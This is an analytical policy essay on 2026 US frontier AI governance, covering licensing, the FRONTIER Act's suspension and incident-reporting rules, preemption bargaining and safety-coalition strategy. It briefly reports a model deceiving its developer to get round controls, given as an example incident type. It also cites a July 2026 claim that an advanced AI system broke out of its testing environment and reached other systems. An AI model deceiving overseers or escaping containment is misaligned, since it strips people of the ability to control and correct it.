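The strongest argument for a licence is that nobody outside an AI company checks whether its precautions are good enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by Brad Carson of Public First, reports that no American law or proposal requires such a check. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something close to a licence in their AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, according to Fortune's *Congress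 needs an AI framework now* (2026).

Licensing has a mixed record in other fields. Drug approval shows that officials can test products before release, but also that reviewers rush when missing a deadline has serious consequences. European GM approvals show that applications can stall when governments can neither accept nor refuse them. Advocates of a licence should therefore specify who decides when the testers disagree or run out of time, and ask Congress to pay for enough testers. They should also expect the demand to fail in 2027, since it requires the most from a president who favours light rules.

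Campaigners who accept Bostrom's case for a late pause could name the test results that would start and end the pause. Such a demand is harder to dismiss as a call for a permanent ban, and it doesn't lose credibility when a model passes the test.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, contains a limited version of this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

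The same bill would strengthen reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on it, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the first draft, and that three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm. For example, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls would count. Such early signs are more useful than reports of damage. But reports achieve little unless competent people read them, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* doubts that the bill's new Commerce Department office would have the staff or money to do this.

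A safety coalition that expects deadlock should probably put reporting and withdrawal first, because they need the least agreement and remain useful if nothing else passes. It should reserve licensing for the few models that could cause irreversible harm. The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

### Resistance or a bargain

Accelerationists have good reasons to distrust a first AI law. The European rules on GM crops ended up covering gene editing, which hardly existed when governments wrote them, and the American ban on supersonic flight over land stayed in force for years after its justification had gone. While Congress argues, companies release models, and people learn which fears were exaggerated. A company that can easily win a delay may see no reason to offer concessions.

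The main weakness of this position is that the states continue to legislate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more states. Accelerationists also cannot count on the president's order against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Critics of AI have many more places to turn than critics of leaded petrol had in the 1920s.

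Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes another drawback of stalling in *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay. He argues that stalling can affect whether a law passes but gives accelerationists no influence over what it contains. If an accident or a sudden turn in public opinion makes Congress act, legislators will use existing proposals, which opponents of the industry will have written. Leicht also thinks that pure resistance leaves friendly politicians with nothing to say when a primary rival calls for a pause. He wants the industry to help pass a law in 2027 that provides outside oversight of developers and help for workers, and that moderates can defend in 2028.

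Some supporters of light regulation have reached a similar view. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the likelihood of a veto as a chance to pass a modest law that deals with the main concerns. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) expects that overriding state laws will require votes from both parties. The industry is divided. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the first House draft "a constructive starting point", while the trade group NetChoice objected to its audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

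The FRONTIER Act would also give developers some protection. Leicht describes federal policy in 2026 as a licensing system run by improvised executive decisions, sometimes harsh and sometimes absent. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The government would have to justify each order at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. A company planning a release might prefer this known procedure to a sudden call from the White House.

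Accelerationists could secure preemption by offering other concessions. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June 2026 the White House offered to support online-safety laws in return, including a federal age check and protection against AI imitations of performers. That offer might win votes from legislators worried about children, but it would not help prevent a serious AI accident. Such an accident could lead to a halt and new rules for all developers, including careful ones, as Three Mile Island did for reactors, so safeguards against it are in the accelerationists' own interest.

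### Leicht's preemption deal and the groups that refused

In autumn 2025 Leicht proposed such a trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He argued that as AI enters daily life, voters will care most about jobs and children, and politicians will follow them. He expects this to weaken both accelerationists and safety groups. A trade union has no particular reason to spend its influence on the danger of losing control of AI. Safety groups might hope to add a clause to a popular bill about something else, but legislators drop clauses without determined backers when a bill is close to passing. Leading the Future, the industry's political network, could also attack those clauses without opposing the popular parts.

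Leicht concluded that both coalitions should settle while they still had influence. Under his proposed deal, Congress would pass narrow but strong rules for the most advanced models and override a somewhat wider set of state laws. He thought a copy of California's disclosure law would not persuade safety groups, who would need at least light testing before release or some regulation of the companies themselves. He wanted the talks to start in private, because a group seen to be negotiating would lose allies if the talks failed. In *The Night Before Preemption*, written that November, he added that stalling could stop the accelerationists but would not give safety groups a law.

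The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 offered a trade of this kind, and prominent safety groups fought it. Leicht gives two reasons in *The Flood*. The groups expected better terms as AI became a bigger political issue, and they had joined a very broad alliance against preemption, most of whose members would never accept preemption in exchange for protection against catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised against Trahan, one of the draft's two main authors. Leicht complains that the advertisements ignored the safety provisions and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He concedes that neither choice was unreasonable and that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway. He mainly worries that other politicians will conclude that compromising on AI safety brings hostile advertising.

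In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 organisations said that Congress could pass the draft's good provisions at any time and should not have to accept a ban on state rules in exchange. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected that the draft would block state laws without putting federal protections in their place, according to MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. They worried about losing laws on discrimination, privacy and the use of child abuse images in training. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already rejected a similar trade for whistleblower protection, because an employee can't report a violation of a law that no longer applies.

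These objections were about more than tactics. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws.

The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the text. The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It would leave alone state laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, attributes the change to the critics. Bullock now called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Encode, which had campaigned against the draft, called the revision a step in the right direction. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise released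 by Trahan's office, but they are still useful evidence because they come from people who had attacked the draft a few weeks earlier.

The revision also changed which groups would give up their state laws. Unions and children's advocates would keep most of theirs, while the safety coalition would give up its laws in California, New York and Illinois in exchange for a stronger federal version. That should make it easier for safety groups to bargain without betraying their allies.

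Carson's group still had objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Preemption of state rules would begin at once, although the private organisations that would check developers would take years to set up. Preemption would have no end date, whereas in the first draft it would have lapsed after three years. Companies would also decide for themselves whether the benefits of a risky model justified its release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, another group that praised the bill, suggests leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement is working. Congress could easily make that change, which would fix the first problem.

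Leicht's forecast has been only partly right. He expected neither warning signs nor public campaigns to do much for safety laws, but Bullock reports that Trump administration officials changed their tone after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The terms on offer also improved, from a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws in 2025 to the FRONTIER Act. However, Congress has passed neither measure. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

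The disagreement is over how supporting or opposing the June draft would affect the chances of a later law, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the draft was worth 1 to safety groups and had a 10 per cent chance of passing with their support. If it failed, a law in the next Congress would be worth 1.5 and have a 40 per cent chance. Supporting the draft would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.64, against 0.6 for opposing it. If supporting it lost them enough allies to lower the later chance to 35 per cent, support would be worth only 0.57. If opposing it frightened off future sponsors, as Leicht fears, opposition would be a mistake. Nobody has measured either effect, but the seven weeks of revision suggest that refusing the first offer did little damage.

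### Alliances with other critics of AI

Safety groups disagree about how closely to work with people who oppose AI for other reasons. The 99 to 1 Senate vote against preemption is the best argument for a broad alliance. The research group Social Change Lab, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, recommends a single movement that connects striking screenwriters and wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition with the danger of extinction. Campaigners against data centres already share some aims with safety groups. For example, the AI Now Institute's guide for those campaigners includes *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, which urges legislators to oppose preemption.

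Leicht objects that such an alliance can agree on what to stop but on little else. If legislators think a law on power prices has dealt with "AI", safety groups may find that their allies have used up the public's attention. The promises made since the election partly fit this worry. Lau and colleagues list investigations of chips, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk alongside oversight of AI companies. An exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of voters, but the question combined the two.

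The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are a partial counterexample, because they passed while most of the public argument was about other things.

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) identifies several demands that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms could both support for their own reasons, including outside audits, a public record of AI incidents, clear liability and more expertise in government. Safety groups could campaign with others for these and press separately for tests of the most dangerous models. The European campaign against GM crops is a warning against less targeted demands, because it fought useful and doubtful varieties alike. Leicht also wants more safety organisations, some of them close to Republicans, because a cause represented by only a few similar groups is easy to caricature.

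### Whether radicals help moderates

Researchers have studied radical tactics in other movements more than in AI safety. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as militant groups became prominent. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, using descriptions of the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more, and saw it as more reasonable, when they also read about a group that used radical tactics such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

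Social Change Lab's researchers and a colleague found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so other events that week could explain some of the change.

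Radicals can also damage their cause. In separate experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved enough white voters towards the Republicans to decide that year's presidential election, whereas peaceful protests earlier in the decade had helped the civil rights cause.

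These findings apply to AI only loosely. The contrast between moderates and radicals works when people can tell them apart, and most voters know of no AI safety group. Safety advocates also depend on people inside the companies, who write the safety frameworks and sometimes disclose what their employers would rather keep quiet. Hunger strikes and peaceful marches probably do little harm to that relationship. Sabotage or threats would give companies a reason for more secrecy, much as attacks on GM trial plots made useful experiments harder to run. Moderates would be wise to condemn such acts quickly, and would be morally obliged to anyway.

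### Possible brokers and forums

Trahan and Obernolte are the closest the dispute has to policy brokers. They come from different parties, and they rewrote their bill after hearing from critics. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office quotes a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, describing the bill as imperfect but able to pass. A broker would make that kind of argument for compromise, but the bill did not pass.

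Congress has not agreed on where to handle AI policy. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. Arnold and Toner write that his series of AI forums led to few concrete recommendations beyond more investment.

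Some evidence supports giving opponents a place to exchange information. In *How Can Political Conflict in Adversarial Policy Networks Promote their Coordination?*, Lee and Lee surveyed and interviewed people involved in New York's fracking dispute. Participants who shared information did not treat each other as direct rivals, even when they had different roles. Lee and Lee recommend neutral intermediaries and a common platform. The causation may partly run the other way, since people are readier to share information with those they don't see as rivals.

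The academic panel whose report led to California's SB 53 is a better model than a televised committee, because it dealt with a limited question. A federal equivalent, perhaps under the National Academies of Sciences, could ask how fast a developer can shut down a model, which test results should count as signs of imminent danger, and how long outside evaluators need to prepare. Both coalitions have people who could argue about these questions with evidence. The panel could not settle how much risk of extinction is acceptable, because that disagreement is about values.

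Mediation research suggests that a panel would need at least a year of meetings, but Leicht, in his earlier essay on the phases of AI politics, expects the opportunity to legislate to end when the presidential primaries begin. The panel would therefore have to start early in 2027 and report within months, or work out the details after Congress had passed the outline of a law.

### If the harm is irreversible, or rivals go ahead

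Many safety advocates will answer that trade-offs of this kind are useless when the possible harm is extinction, because early detection and quick withdrawal don't help if the first serious failure kills everyone. This is a sound objection to relying on those two demands alone, but a weaker argument for unlimited delay, because delay is only worthwhile if it lowers the risk.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss worth 10,000, and otherwise brings benefits of 10 a year. The expected loss is 100, and each year of delay forgoes 9.9 in expected benefits. If testing removed the whole risk, a wait of about ten years would be justified. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the longest justified wait would be about five weeks. The justified wait therefore depends heavily on both the size of the catastrophe and how much risk researchers can remove in the time.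 Someone who gives extinction unlimited weight will reject this calculation, and case histories cannot settle that disagreement.

The objection also affects when testing should happen. A dangerous system could cause harm before its public release, the stage that most debate concerns. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pointed out in July 2026 that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered this. Safety advocates who fear irreversible harm should therefore ask for checks before companies use a new model internally, even if that means accepting lighter rules on ordinary products.

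Accelerationists raise the equally serious objection that a rival will deploy the technology anyway. A national rule still protects the people it covers from local harms, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, provided it applies to foreign models too. When harms cross borders, delay protects people only while rivals remain behind. A 90-day suspension fits within the one-year lead forecasters have estimated, but a three-year licence queue does not. A law also binds every developer in the country at once, so a cautious company does not fall behind its domestic competitors.

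Governments can lengthen the lead as well as use it up. Lau and colleagues report that American officials had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip. Members of both parties now want stricter export controls. Accelerationists who cite China as the reason to avoid safeguards have a strong reason to support these controls, and safety advocates could use the extra time for testing. If the controls fail, a long pause would be worthwhile only under an agreement with China.

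### How much evidence supports each recommendation

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Put adequate staff and a way out of deadlock into any licence | Case evidence from drug reviews and European GM approvals |
| Protect insiders who report problems | Case evidence from the reactor cooling hearings |
| Shorten detection and withdrawal first | The break-even calculation, with leaded petrol as a case of slow detection and removal |
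| Accelerationists should accept safeguards against a disaster | Reactor regulation after Three Mile Island, extended to AI by argument |
| Trade state safety laws for a stronger federal law | Argument, plus one bill that improved after critics rejected the first draft |
| Campaign jointly on shared demands and separately on catastrophe | Mostly argument, with partial support from GM crops and the state AI laws |
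| Avoid sabotage and threats | Experiments and surveys on other movements, with mixed results |
| Give a neutral panel narrow factual questions | Case evidence from Cambridge and California, and one fracking survey |
| Test the most dangerous models before internal use | Argument, plus the escape from a test environment in July 2026 |
| Keep delays shorter than the lead over rivals | Argument, based on an uncertain estimate of the lead |
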